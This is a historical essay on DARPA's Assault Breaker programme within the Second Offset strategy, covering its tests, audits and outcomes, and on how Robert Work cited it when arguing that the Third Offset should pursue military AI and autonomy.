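# Assault Breaker and the Second Offset as a Model for Military AI

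## The military problem of the 1970s and the idea of an offset

An offset strategy is an attempt to cancel a rival's military advantage, usually in numbers, through better technology and new ways of fighting rather than by matching it weapon for weapon. American defence officials count three. The First Offset, in the 1950s, relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for battlefield use, to counter the much larger Soviet army. The Second, from the 1970s, replaced part of that nuclear threat with precision weapons and sensor networks. The Third, which the Pentagon launched in 2014, sought a similar lead through artificial intelligence and autonomy. The numbering is recent. In the late 1970s, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and his research chief William Perry spoke simply of the "Offset Strategy", according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003),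 a history commissioned by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

Assault Breaker was one programme within that strategy. DARPA began it in 1978 to show that an airborne radar, missiles and guided submunitions (small weapons, released together from one missile, that find their own targets) could destroy Soviet tanks far behind the front. The purpose was deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens the attacker with unbearable damage, whoever wins the battle. By the mid-1970s American planners had begun to doubt that threats of punishment were credible, and they doubted just as much that NATO could prevent a Soviet victory in Germany.

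### Waves of attack and a shallow defence

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, faced each other across the border between East and West Germany. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991) describes a Soviet doctrine of attacking in successive waves, or echelons. The first wave would try to break through NATO's line at a few chosen points. Depending on how that assault went, fresh forces would reinforce it, drive into NATO's rear to disrupt its supplies, or pursue a beaten defender. Western planners called these later waves the follow-on forces.

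In *An Assessment of Soviet Forces Facing NATO* (1977), the analysts Joseph Braddock and Fred Wikner expected Soviet armies to advance along six to eight routes and cover 600 kilometres in about two weeks, before large reinforcements could arrive. They took their daily rates from Soviet military writing, which gave 20 to 40 kilometres during a breakthrough and 50 to 80 or more afterwards, roughly double what Soviet forces had managed in the Second World War. The schedule required an average of about 43 kilometres a day, above the breakthrough rate, which left little room for delay. They worked from doctrine, exercises and old campaigns, and nobody had shown that a modern army could keep to this schedule.

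NATO had little ground to give up while it waited for help. In *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, published by War on the Rocks, the defence scholar Robert Tomes writes that a single battalion at the front might have met as many as 120 tanks within thirty minutes. He adds that analysts disagreed widely about whether a surprise attack was likely.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, met in San Diego in August 1976. Its report, *Conventional Counterforce Against a Pact Attack* (1977), sets out what the difference in numbers meant for NATO and gives the ratios below. The task force did not count forces itself but repeated the ratios that other sources typically attributed to the Pact. The last column shows the margin by which each NATO weapon or soldier would have to outperform its counterpart to make up for the difference in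 numbers.

| | Warsaw Pact to NATO | Margin NATO would need |
|---|---|---|
| Combat personnel | 3 to 2 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Tanks | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Artillery | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 3 to 2 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Tactical aircraft | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The Pact also had twice the reserves. NATO led in helicopters, by three to one.

The margins follow from a model that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. In it, two uniform forces shoot at each other, and each loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. The strength of a force then equals the effectiveness of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. If 100 units meet 50 of the same quality, the larger force is four times as strong (100² to 50²) and wipes out the smaller while losing 14 percent of its own units. If the smaller force's weapons are twice as good, the larger force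 still wins but loses 30 percent. The board's members granted that real war, with its many kinds of weapon and constant movement, is messier, but they thought the underlying mechanism still held. They found it hard to imagine a tank nine times as good as another.

But Lanchester's square law only applies to weapons that can fire at the enemy, and a tank on a road 60 kilometres behind the front cannot. Under the law, 100 units that arrive in two separate waves of 50 have half the strength of 100 that fight together (twice 50² is 5,000, against 10,000 for 100²). This was a reason to attack the follow-on forces, and the board advised NATO to look for lopsided engagements, such as hitting Soviet vehicles on the road before they were in position to fire. It valued information on the same grounds. If better command arrangements brought 30 percent more of a weapon to bear and made each one 20 percent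 more effective, the strength of that weapon would slightly more than double, since 1.2 × 1.3² is 2.03.

The counts are only a partial measure of military strength, because the board set aside training, morale and leadership, whose effects it called debatable. They also do not show that the West was too poor to compete. In his last report to Congress, *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1982*, Brown (1981) wrote that NATO spent as much on defence as the Warsaw Pact and still lagged in many categories. He attributed this partly to personnel costs but more to duplication among the allies. NATO governments were unwilling to organise and pay for a force that matched the Pact tank for tank, and an offset let them avoid having to.

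### Why the nuclear threat lost its force

The First Offset had addressed the same imbalance by threatening to use nuclear weapons against the advancing columns if NATO's conventional defence failed. The threat was easiest to believe while the United States was far ahead in long-range bombers and missiles, because Moscow then had strong reasons not to reply in kind. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had reached rough parity. According to Rebecca Grant (2016) in *Air Force Magazine*, the Soviet Union passed the United States in total warheads in 1978, with 25,393 to 24,243.

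Parity made a nuclear battle in Germany more likely to escalate into American and Soviet strikes on each other's territory. It also made the decision to start such a battle harder for the Europeans, on whose land the first weapons would explode. Van Atta, Cook and colleagues (2003), in *Transformation and Transition*, the second volume of the DARPA history, write that planners could hardly imagine European governments approving nuclear use early enough to stop a breakthrough. A surprise attack might also overrun the ground launchers, and Soviet air defences might stop the aircraft that carried the other nuclear weapons. In 1980 testimony quoted by Grant, Brown told Congress that the United States relied mainly on conventional forces to deter a conventional attack.

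### What planners took from the October War

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and American officers saw modern Soviet weapons used on a large scale. Israel's victory did little to reassure them. Until then the only good weapon against a tank had been the gun of another tank. Now Egyptian infantry stopped Israeli armour with guided missiles that a soldier could carry, and Soviet-made air defences inflicted heavy losses on the aircraft that might have supported the tanks. Those losses were worrying because NATO was counting on air power to make up for its weakness on the ground.

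The rate of loss was also a shock. As Tomes recounts in War on the Rocks, the two sides together lost more armour and artillery than the US Army had in Europe, and they used ammunition so quickly that it cast doubt on whether NATO's stocks were large enough. Some planners concluded that a war in Germany at that pace would force NATO to use nuclear weapons even sooner than they had feared.

The same evidence could encourage the defender, because if cheap guided weapons killed tanks, the side with fewer tanks had the most to gain from them. General William DePuy, the first head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, drew the lesson in 1974: "What can be seen, can be hit. What can be hit can be killed." There was similar evidence from Vietnam, where American aircraft used laser-guided bombs in 1972 to bring down the Thanh Hoa Bridge after 871 attacks had failed.

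The Defense Science Board was more cautious about applying these results to Germany. Cloud, hills and dense air defences could all defeat a weapon that needed a clear view of its target. The board also cited Army studies of TOW, the main American anti-tank missile, in which Soviet artillery fire on the missile crews cut TOW's share of tank kills from 45 percent to 10 percent. There would also be far more targets. The board expected 400 to 600 armoured vehicles to come through a single breach within two or three hours, so guided weapons that engaged one target at a time would not be enough.

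### From studies to a programme

The search for alternatives had started before the October War. DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for research on nuclear weapons and their effects, jointly paid for the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program. Its technology panel first met on 31 August 1973, five weeks before the war. One panel wrote scenarios for wars in Europe and Asia, using real maps and targets and realistic timing. Two others, on advanced technology and on munitions, worked out which weapons each scenario would require.

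Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who championed the Third Offset, described the programme in 2015 as a search for better ways to respond to a Warsaw Pact attack, but its remit was wider. The sponsors wanted more options against "limited Soviet aggression", and the panels considered both nuclear and conventional weapons. According to Van Atta and colleagues, the discussions converged over time on precision strikes from a distance. A follow-on study under Braddock predicted in detail how the Pact would attack and found that NATO could disrupt the assault with a few nuclear weapons for each Army division, or with conventional weapons if they were accurate enough.

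In August 1974 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, issued a paper on hitting moving targets in Europe. Van Atta and colleagues, also writing for IDA, credit it with two points. The first was that guided submunitions would be very useful if engineers could make them work, because a single missile could then attack several tanks. The second was that the radar and the missile needed a live link. A column moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres every minute, so a missile aimed at the spot where the radar last detected it will arrive after the column has moved on. The radar has to keep tracking the column, and someone has to correct the missile's course in flight until it releases the submunitions close enough to find the vehicles themselves.

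Robert Moore, of DARPA's tactical technology office, combined these ideas with proposals from his own staff and from the contractor Martin Marietta. He asked Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, to work out a complete system. DARPA did not fund the project at first. Some in the agency objected that it would spend a great deal of money mostly on joining existing or nearly finished technology, when DARPA's job was to invent new technology.

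The Defense Science Board's 1976 summer study gave Moore's idea the backing it needed. It found that the sensors generally existed, at least as laboratory models, but only some of the weapons were within reach. Guided submunitions were the furthest from ready, as their feasibility and cost were both unproven. Unguided bomblets could not replace them, because vehicles on a road are small and spread out and most of the bomblets would miss. Although nobody had yet built such a weapon, the board estimated that an $80,000 missile could carry 18 guided submunitions, at a total cost of about $9,400 for each one delivered.

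The board also saw an organisational obstacle. The system would need Army and Air Force equipment to work together, but no office in the Pentagon was responsible for that kind of integration, and the board's members doubted that the existing arrangements were adequate. According to Van Atta and colleagues, they also noted that nobody had made an organised attempt to combine the components and demonstrate the result, and they recommended doing so.

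This endorsement was less independent than it looks. Braddock sat on the panel, as did Robert Whalen of Martin Marietta, whose company's missile was among the options under review. People who had described the threat or had a remedy to sell therefore helped judge whether the remedy was promising. They could still have been right, and they were open about the missing submunitions. But the 1974 and 1976 studies and the DARPA proposal drew on the same small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate confirmations would be.

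### Perry, Brown and the rest of the Second Offset

Perry, who had made his career in defence electronics, took charge of Pentagon research in 1977. Early the next year he told the Senate that precision weapons offered "our greatest single potential for force multiplication". He set three objectives for these weapons: to see every high-value target on the battlefield at any time, to make a direct hit on any target American forces could see, and to destroy any target they could hit. The United States would then not have to compete "tank for tank" and could instead compete in an area where it had a lasting lead.

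Each of Perry's three objectives depends on the one before it, so a force that achieves each step four times in five destroys only about half of its targets (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). Perry was stating an aim, though, and he told the senators that the programmes were converging on it rapidly.

Brown had asked Perry to help him "deal with the Soviets", and his backing gave Perry the authority to press the armed services to adopt ideas they had not asked for. DARPA's budget nearly doubled between 1977 and 1981. Brown later said that the Carter administration started and developed the programmes, Reagan's paid for many of them and Bush's used them. This is a little generous to Carter's team, because Malcolm Currie, Perry's predecessor under President Ford, had already set DARPA to work on the Soviet build-up. Van Atta and colleagues describe Perry as raising Currie's technology strategy to the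 level of a defence strategy.

Much of that strategy lay outside Assault Breaker. Stealth aircraft dealt with the threat from air defences that the October War had exposed, because they reflect so little radar energy that those defences struggle to find them. DARPA's test aircraft flew in 1977, and Brown ordered that only technology, not money, should limit the pace of what followed. The Air Force received its first F-117A in 1981. The satellite navigation system GPS also had separate origins. The Air Force took over its development in 1973, and after the launches of 1978 it could fix a position in three dimensions. Years later it guided bombs through cloud, which laser guidance could not do. Brown also speeded up AWACS, a radar aircraft that detects other aircraft, while the Army was buying a new tank, a new infantry vehicle and two new helicopters.

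Assault Breaker depended more than any other part of the Second Offset on making many separate systems work together. DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, agreed to fund it in May 1978 because it might greatly improve NATO's chances against a Soviet conventional attack. But he worried, as he told Van Atta and colleagues years later, that the system was "fragile", a string of separate capabilities, and that nobody knew how well they would hold up in combat.

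## Assault Breaker: how it worked, what the tests showed and what was built

Fossum feared that Assault Breaker was a string of separate capabilities, and a single attack would have used nearly all of them in turn. In *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 11 steps between the radar's first sweep and the strike on a tank.

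### One engagement, step by step

An aircraft carrying the Pave Mover radar would fly on NATO's side of the front and look sideways into enemy territory (step 1). One of the radar's two modes detected moving targets through the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the object reflecting it approaches or recedes. This let the radar distinguish moving vehicles from the ground around them over a wide area, but it revealed little about what the vehicles were, and a column that halted would vanish from the screen. The other mode, synthetic aperture radar, combined echoes gathered along the aircraft's path as if one very long antenna had received them. This produced a detailed image of a small area, including parked vehicles. Because images took far more computing, the radar switched between the modes. Carlo Kopp (1984), in *Precision Guided Munitions*, an enthusiastic account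 for an aviation magazine, writes that the radar could follow six groups of vehicles at once.

The aircraft did little processing and sent its data by radio to a ground station (step 2), where computers and operators searched for worthwhile targets (step 3) and a commander decided whether to attack (step 4). The missile was launched from the ground (step 5) and at first steered by inertial navigation, which works out position from measured accelerations (step 6). This was accurate enough for a parked target, but for a moving one the radar had to find the missile as it flew into the beam and then track both missile and column (step 7), so that the ground station could send a correction (step 8). According to Kopp, the station attached a short digital message to the end of the radar's pulses, giving the missile its own position, the position and speed of the middle of the column, and the pattern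 in which to scatter the submunitions.

The missile released its submunitions inside a "basket", a volume of air from which they could find the vehicles (step 9). The submunitions then had to detect the tanks (step 10) and attack them (step 11). DARPA tried two designs of submunition.

The terminally guided submunition, or TGSM, was a small unpowered glider that had to hit its target. It hung nose-down from a parachute while its infrared seeker scanned the ground in a spiral from about 900 metres. If the seeker found nothing, it scanned again from lower. When it detected something with the heat and size of a tank, the TGSM dropped its parachute and dived onto the target's thin top armour.

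The Skeet could attack a tank from about 100 metres away. It was a squat cylinder, less than ten centimetres across, that was thrown out spinning. A weight on one side made it wobble, so that its fixed infrared sensor swept the ground. When the sensor detected the sudden change in temperature at a tank, an explosive charge forged a metal plate into a slug and fired it at the tank.

Van Atta and colleagues reported in 2003 that Skeet-type weapons were five to ten times cheaper than TGSMs, but that a TGSM could search an area about 50 times larger and pierce thicker armour. By these figures, TGSMs could search five to ten times as much ground for the same money. Skeets needed the radar and missile to deliver them more accurately.

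### Two of everything

DARPA ran the programme itself, without the usual lead contractor to integrate the parts. The Army's missile command acted as its agent for the missile and submunitions, and an Air Force electronics division did the same for the radar. Congress was sceptical of this arrangement and delayed funding for a year, so DARPA started with money it already had.

At least two companies competed on each main component. Hughes and Norden built rival radars and ground stations. Martin Marietta turned the Patriot air-defence missile into the T-16, and Vought turned the Army's Lance into the T-22. General Dynamics made the TGSM, and Avco made the Skeet.

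The work had four phases. DARPA first checked that the component technologies existed and that they could form a workable system, given their estimated performance. It then tested the critical components in parallel, joined them in increasingly complex combinations, and finally tested the combined system against tanks at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

In component tests, both submunitions' infrared seekers could pick out tanks from a warm background. Seekers using millimetre-wave radar, which copes better with cloud and smoke, failed their free-fall tests, and DARPA dropped them in 1980. Both radars could locate and track vehicles and guide a missile in flight, but their software proved much larger than estimated. In their 1991 history, Van Atta and colleagues attribute a delay of about a year to the radar problems.

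### What happened at White Sands

In 1981 the Pentagon told Congress that each missile would fly six more times from the ground: twice with dummy submunitions, twice with live ones against parked tanks, and twice as part of the whole system against moving targets. It also planned about six launches from aircraft. The programme did not complete these tests. Andreas Parsch (2003), in *Assault Breaker*, counts 14 flights in 1981 and 1982, ten by the T-16 and four by the T-22. Relatively few went without problems, and the system never faced several moving targets at once.

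The 1991 history dates the final tests to late 1982, with a ground radar used in place of Pave Mover. Several attempts failed. The last produced the result that people remember, in which five TGSMs made direct hits on five stationary tanks, one on each. The Skeets hit nothing in these final tests.

Tomes, in War on the Rocks, dates a successful demonstration to late 1981, about a year before the five hits. He probably means earlier firings. Under GAO's schedule, the ground-launched tests were to end in late 1981, and work on the radar and air-launched missiles was to continue to mid-1982, so his date fits either the first ground-launched flights or the original plan. Tomes also says the system destroyed tanks ninety miles (145 kilometres) away, but Parsch gives the two missiles ranges of about 100 and 120 kilometres. Tomes may be describing the design together with the tests.

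Accounts of the five hits themselves disagree more seriously. The 2003 history presents them as the climax of the combined missile tests, but later in the same chapter it says the submunitions were dropped from aircraft, not from a missile. If that is right, the test covered only the last two of GAO's 11 steps. Kopp's caption to a photograph of what seems to be the same strike mentions nine tanks, five of them the intended targets.

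Five out of five is also a small sample. Submunitions that each hit only 55 percent of the time would still score five out of five in about one test in 20 (0.55⁵ is about 0.05), and this was the one good result after several failures.

### The audit and the reply

GAO published its audit in February 1981, early in the flight programme, so it assessed what the planned tests could prove. It cited an Army study that called the test conditions "benign". DARPA intended to simulate command, control and communications, although the real links would have to be secure, resistant to jamming and almost instantaneous. The seekers would get little testing in varied terrain and weather or against countermeasures.

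Beyond the tests, GAO reported that the radar could not tell a tank from a truck, which a joint Army and Air Force group had warned might jeopardise the concept. GAO also noted that the designers had assumed Soviet tanks would travel in certain groupings. The Pentagon had not yet formally analysed, or confirmed with its intelligence agency, how the enemy would behave once NATO fielded such a missile.

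GAO reported a preliminary price of $5.3 billion for a minimum capability, enough to cover the fronts of two American corps. About $4.2 billion was for a new Army missile system, which was also meant to carry nuclear warheads. Five radars came to $510 million, 500 air-launched missiles to $390 million, and the demonstration itself to $130 million. The total excluded operating costs, and early Pentagon analyses suggested that many more than five radars might be needed.

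GAO gave no reliability figures, but if each of the 11 steps worked 95 percent of the time and failures were independent, the whole sequence would succeed 57 percent of the time (0.95¹¹ is 0.57). To reach 90 percent overall, each step would have to work about 99 percent of the time.

In practice the steps are not independent, and one can sometimes make up for a failure in another. Kopp reports that some T-16s wandered off course because of trouble with their star-sighting navigation, and that Pave Mover found them and steered them back. A commander could also fire several missiles at one column. But jamming might break the links to the ground station and the missile at the same time, and shooting down the radar aircraft would stop every attack that depended on it.

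Van Atta and colleagues answered this kind of criticism in 1991. They granted that the last test was simplified, but thought its conditions were probably the best that the money and schedule allowed. They argued that DARPA had established proof of concept, meaning that the system could work at all, and that the services could have begun full-scale engineering. This is a reasonable conclusion about the components, but it is harder to accept for the complete system, which was meant to hit moving columns and never attacked one from start to finish.

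Even the submunitions needed more work before they could be used as weapons. General Donald Keith, the Army's research chief, told Congress in 1981 that a successful demonstration would show that the infrared sensor worked, but that engineers would still have to shrink the sensor and warhead to fit inside a missile.

### Why the services took the parts and left the system

General Donn Starry, who ran the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, and General William Creech of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command both supported Assault Breaker and wanted their services to cooperate against Soviet armour. But the complete system would have made the Army depend on an Air Force radar, Pave Mover, to aim its missiles, and Army officials told GAO they feared the radar would be in use elsewhere when they needed it. The Air Force would have had to find targets for the Army, when it was used to attacking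 them itself.

Money was just as big an obstacle. The Army was buying M1 tanks and the Air Force F-16 fighters, and a missile that destroyed tanks from 100 kilometres away might weaken the case for both. A senior Army general told a DARPA manager in 1978 that "the Army doesn't like missiles". The Air Force's weapons developers did not want a ballistic missile on their aircraft and preferred a cruise missile that could loiter over the battlefield. Each service also had its own programmes against the same targets, which promised many of the same benefits without having to work with the other service.

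Van Atta and colleagues treat most of this as institutional resistance, though they concede that tests on stationary tanks were unlikely to persuade officers who might soon have to fight with the system. Parsch attributes the programme's end in late 1982 to high costs and limited success. The two accounts are compatible, because a service with other priorities had good technical reasons to wait, and waiting also protected its own programmes.

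The Pentagon tried to keep the parts of the program together through a joint missile office, but in May 1984 the Army and Air Force chiefs of staff agreed to divide the work. The Army would build a ground-launched missile and the Air Force an air-launched cruise missile. The Air Force would also operate a single type of radar aircraft, with dedicated support for Army commanders. An Army general told the Senate, "We never had that before." That September the Air Force withdrew its staff from the joint office.

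### JSTARS, ATACMS and the bill

Pave Mover became JSTARS, the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System, carried in a converted Boeing 707. The Air Force gave Grumman the development contract in 1985, and the radar made its first full test flight in December 1988. By then its software had about 1.7 million lines of code. The developers put off the hard problem of steering missiles from the aircraft, and in 2003 JSTARS still could not send a missile a new aim point in flight. It therefore lacked the live link that the 1974 IDA study had described as essential for hitting moving vehicles.

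The T-22 led to ATACMS, the Army Tactical Missile System, which entered full development in 1986. It fitted the Army's existing rocket launcher and so required no new units, which helped it win acceptance. The first version carried unguided bomblets for use against air-defence sites, supply depots and other soft targets. In 1976, the Defense Science Board had ruled out such bomblets against tanks on a road. The Army left the tank-killing version for later.

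DARPA spent about $155 million on Assault Breaker and the studies that led to it, and another $50 million on Pave Mover and its forerunner. The services spent nearly $200 million on related work up to 1984. In 1991 Van Atta and colleagues expected JSTARS and ATACMS to cost close to $10 billion together. DARPA's spending equaled about 2 percent of that. The $10 billion did not yet cover a guided submunition that could destroy a moving tank.

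### NATO adopts the idea

The tests influenced strategy more than the services' budgets. They encouraged General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, in his proposal for Follow-On Forces Attack, a concept the alliance adopted in November 1984. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rogers proposed to make up for NATO's shallow defence by using precision weapons to strike later waves of enemy forces behind their own lines, before they reached the front.

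The concept extended beyond Assault Breaker to include aircraft and many other weapons. *New Technology for NATO* (1987), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that most studies recommended concentrating on forces within 100 to 150 kilometres of the front, because attacks there would help the defenders soonest.

Some European governments feared that attacking distant targets would draw money and attention away from the first battle at the border, which NATO might lose before any follow-on forces arrived. Others doubted that such complicated technology would survive combat. West Germany worried that firing ballistic missiles deep into the Soviet rear might start a nuclear war on its own soil. The T-22 was derived from the Lance, a nuclear missile, and a Soviet commander could not easily have told what an incoming one carried.

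European allies also had a commercial objection. The concept suited weapons already under development in the United States that had no European counterparts, so it looked like a request to buy American. According to *New Technology for NATO*, the dispute faded once planners counted much of what European industry was producing as part of the concept and the allies arranged joint projects. NATO had adopted a general aim, which was much easier to agree on than a particular system. Member states mostly redirected existing programmes and did not commit new money.

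### The Gulf War and after

The first combat test came in 1991 in Iraq and Kuwait, where the United States sent two JSTARS aircraft that were still under development. They flew 49 combat sorties, totalling more than 500 hours. During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, they detected about 80 Iraqi vehicles on their way to reinforce the attack, and other aircraft stopped the column. JSTARS later tracked Iraqi forces retreating from Kuwait City and gave commanders the information they needed to bomb them.

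This was good evidence for the first part of the Assault Breaker idea, that an airborne radar could find a second wave in time for someone to attack it. The rest of the sequence differed from the plan. The Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles at air-defence and supply sites, artillery and rocket positions, and bridges. Tomes writes that the missiles worked together with JSTARS, and calls the war the first combat test of Assault Breaker's essential elements. But the missiles carried no tank-seeking submunitions, and piloted aircraft attacked the moving columns, although Assault Breaker was supposed to make such missions unnecessary. The aircraft flew over open desert and faced weaker air defences than NATO had expected in Germany.

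Congress wanted to buy JSTARS faster after the war. The Air Force resisted because it thought combat had shown where the system needed more work. The aircraft was useful in bad weather and rough terrain during peacekeeping over Bosnia in 1995 and 1996. But the Pentagon's chief tester found that it could not reach the altitude or stay on station for the time required.

The Army's search for a tank-killing payload ended with a cancelled weapon, the Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition (BAT), which had begun as a secret programme in 1984. BAT found a column by the sound of its engines and then glided onto a vehicle using an infrared seeker, so it could tolerate larger errors in the target's location. It was first meant to be carried by a stealthy cruise missile. The Army left that project, and the Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1994 after its estimated unit cost rose from $728,000 to more than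 $2 million. BAT then moved to ATACMS, with 13 in each missile. GAO's *Brilliant Antiarmor Submunition* (1997) judged the Army's plan to start production that December premature, because a crucial technical demonstration would not be finished in time. The Army received small numbers from 2002, and the Pentagon cancelled the BAT version of ATACMS in 2003.

The Skeet missed every tank in the final tests at White Sands but later entered service. The Air Force put it into a bomb called the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon. According to Kopp, the bomb was first used in combat in 2003, against Iraqi armour. An aircraft still had to carry the bomb to the target area.

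DARPA's own short history, *Assault Breaker*, credits the programme with the foundations of several weapons "fielded with high success", including JSTARS and ATACMS. Van Atta and colleagues, although they were writing for DARPA, concluded that the move from a proven concept to an integrated set of weapons "largely failed", and took so long that the Soviet threat had mostly gone before the technology arrived. They had pointed out in 1991 that the services could be seen as following plans older than Assault Breaker, with ATACMS as the replacement for Lance that the Army had wanted anyway. It is therefore uncertain how much later, or in what form, these weapons would have appeared without the programme.

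## How Robert Work used Assault Breaker to argue for military AI

Robert Work was the Pentagon's second-ranking official as deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. He cited Assault Breaker as proof that new technology could deter a great power, three decades after the Army and Air Force divided up the program. Before becoming deputy secretary, he had spent 27 years in the Marine Corps, served as under secretary of the Navy, and run the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for about a year.

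Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, launched Work's project, officially the Defense Innovation Initiative, at a conference in California on 15 November 2014. It soon became known as the Third Offset. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*, Hagel compared its potential to that of the nuclear build-up of the 1950s. Nine days later President Obama announced Hagel's resignation. *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014), an article on the website of the think tank CNAS, called the initiative Work's "brainchild" and credited Hagel with protecting it. Greg Grant, who advised Work at the Pentagon, told Small Wars Journal (2025) that Work wanted to shake the department out of "a period of lethargy".

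CNAS promoted the idea from outside. *Press Note* (FitzGerald and Brimley, 2014) explained Hagel's speech to journalists and disclosed that Work had been the think tank's chief executive. Ben FitzGerald and Shawn Brimley also directed CNAS's Beyond Offset project, whose essays included Robert Tomes's history of Assault Breaker. One of the project's two chairs, William Lynn, was a former deputy secretary of defense who then ran the defence contractor DRS Technologies. DRS paid for working groups that contributed to *While We Can* (Brimley, 2015), which argued for a new offset. Brimley acknowledged "a great intellectual debt" to Work, though he had not consulted him on the report. He published it on the day he hosted Work's main speech on the subject. FitzGerald and Brimley were open about these ties, but CNAS was hardly an independent check on Work's version of history.

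### From parity to a public demonstration

Work set out his argument most fully at CNAS in December 2015, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*. He started from guided-munitions parity, where a rival can fire precision weapons as far, as accurately and in as large numbers as the United States can. Work said that Russia and China were spending heavily to reach it. He said in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016) that they had roughly reached parity.

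Work's evidence came from recent wars. Russia was firing long-range missiles into Syria from ships, submarines and bombers. In eastern Ukraine, commanders reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their using a radio. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Glimpse of the Pacing Competitor*, Work summarised this as "If you emit, you die." Brimley added that in 1996 the United States could send two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan at fairly low risk, but by 2015 China had missiles designed to hit large ships. Meanwhile, the average range of the aircraft on American carriers had fallen from about 1,000 nautical miles in the Cold War to less than 600, so the carriers had to sail closer to the coast. Still, Brimley considered American forces the most capable in the world and expected them to win, though with heavier losses, which is a milder claim than parity.

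Work then argued that the hardest operational problem should guide research. In the 1970s that problem was the successive waves of a Soviet attack. In 2015 it was moving a force across an ocean and into a region under long-range missile fire, then fighting an equally well-armed opponent there, all under cyber and electronic attack. The Pentagon started a new Long Range Research and Development Planning Program, named after the 1973 study, to look for solutions. In the Department of Defense's November 2015 transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work said that the new study and two other reviews agreed 70 to 75 percent of the time, which gave him confidence. But all three came from the same department and looked at much the same problem, so one would expect them to agree often.

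Work also argued that new technology had to come with new units and doctrine. His model was AirLand Battle, the Army's 1982 doctrine for fighting the first Soviet wave while striking the waves behind it. His example of failure was the Army's 1956 reorganisation of its divisions into battle groups that would spread out to survive nuclear attack and come together to fight. The Army abandoned this structure in 1961 because the available technology could not support it.

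The last step was to show the opponent enough of the new force to convince him that an attack would fail. The Pentagon would "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage". Work expected the 2017 budget to include about $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations.

Assault Breaker illustrated every step, since it began with a specific military problem and contributed to AirLand Battle and NATO's plans to attack follow-on forces. It mattered most for the last step, because it was Work's main example of a demonstration that had changed Soviet thinking. Work said of offsets that "we've done this twice before" and "we know it works."

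At a CNAS forum in January 2015, Work noted that, unlike during the Second Offset, the United States had several competitors, and companies rather than military laboratories were driving the important technologies (transcript in Work and Palomeros, 2015, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*). He expected the American lead to be shorter this time. He still told the Association of the United States Army, in remarks published by the Department of Defense, that the problems after Vietnam were "pretty darn close to analogous" to the current ones.

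### Why artificial intelligence

The Pentagon chose its historical model before deciding which technologies to pursue. In November 2014 Hagel singled out robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing. Two months later Work's list included sea mines, lasers and electromagnetic guns. Artificial intelligence became central during 2015, largely on the advice of the Defense Science Board, which had backed the idea of Assault Breaker in 1976.

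According to Work, every member of the board's summer study on autonomy believed that AI had reached an "inflection point", after which its power would grow much faster, but they told him "we can't prove it". Work also cited a forecast by Bank of America Merrill Lynch that smart machines would perform 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 percent, and that early adopters would gain an edge over competitors. He said this applied "directly" to military competition. That is a big step, because militaries, unlike manufacturers, have enemies who try to jam or deceive their machines.

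Work's better argument was based on the battle network, which links sensors, command posts and weapons so that a weapon can strike a target detected by a separate sensor. His example was Britain's air defence in the Second World War. Radar and human spotters detected approaching aircraft, command centres chose a response, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns carried it out. If two sides can see and shoot equally far, the advantage may go to the one that understands the situation and decides sooner. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work said the board had advised the Pentagon to put AI and autonomous systems into its battle networks, and that this should make them much more effective.

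He divided the effort into five building blocks. The examples are from his two speeches in late 2015.

| Building block | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines | React faster than people can, or find patterns in large amounts of data | DARPA programmes to let an aircraft work out, during the mission, how to counter an unfamiliar enemy signal |
| Human-machine collaboration | Help people make better decisions | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays data combined from the aircraft's sensors |
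| Assisted human operations | Help individual soldiers perform better | Wearable electronics with combat apps |
| Human-machine combat teaming | Have crewed and uncrewed systems operate together | The Army's Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone |
| Autonomous weapons | Keep weapons working under electronic and cyber attack | A version of the Small Diameter Bomb that does not need GPS |

Several of these examples required little or no machine learning, and some were already in use. The network that would connect them was more ambitious. Work described seven missiles attacking a group of ships. One flies high and tracks how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something new, it reports back, and a learning machine suggests a response. The commander then approves a software change that should make the next seven missiles more effective. Assault Breaker's radar was meant to correct a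 missile's course in flight, whereas this network would also correct the missiles' tactics between salvos. The network would depend just as much on its links, and Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" in the Pentagon about whether anyone could protect them.

Work wanted people to decide when to use lethal force, except when defending against attacks too fast for a human to respond to. He predicted that authoritarian states would prefer full automation because they distrust their own people, and cited Soviet plans for a completely automated battle network. The evidence on Soviet plans is more mixed. *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, a chapter in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 report on NATO, describes Soviet efforts to automate command but also new calls for junior officers to show initiative, since orders from above might arrive too late.

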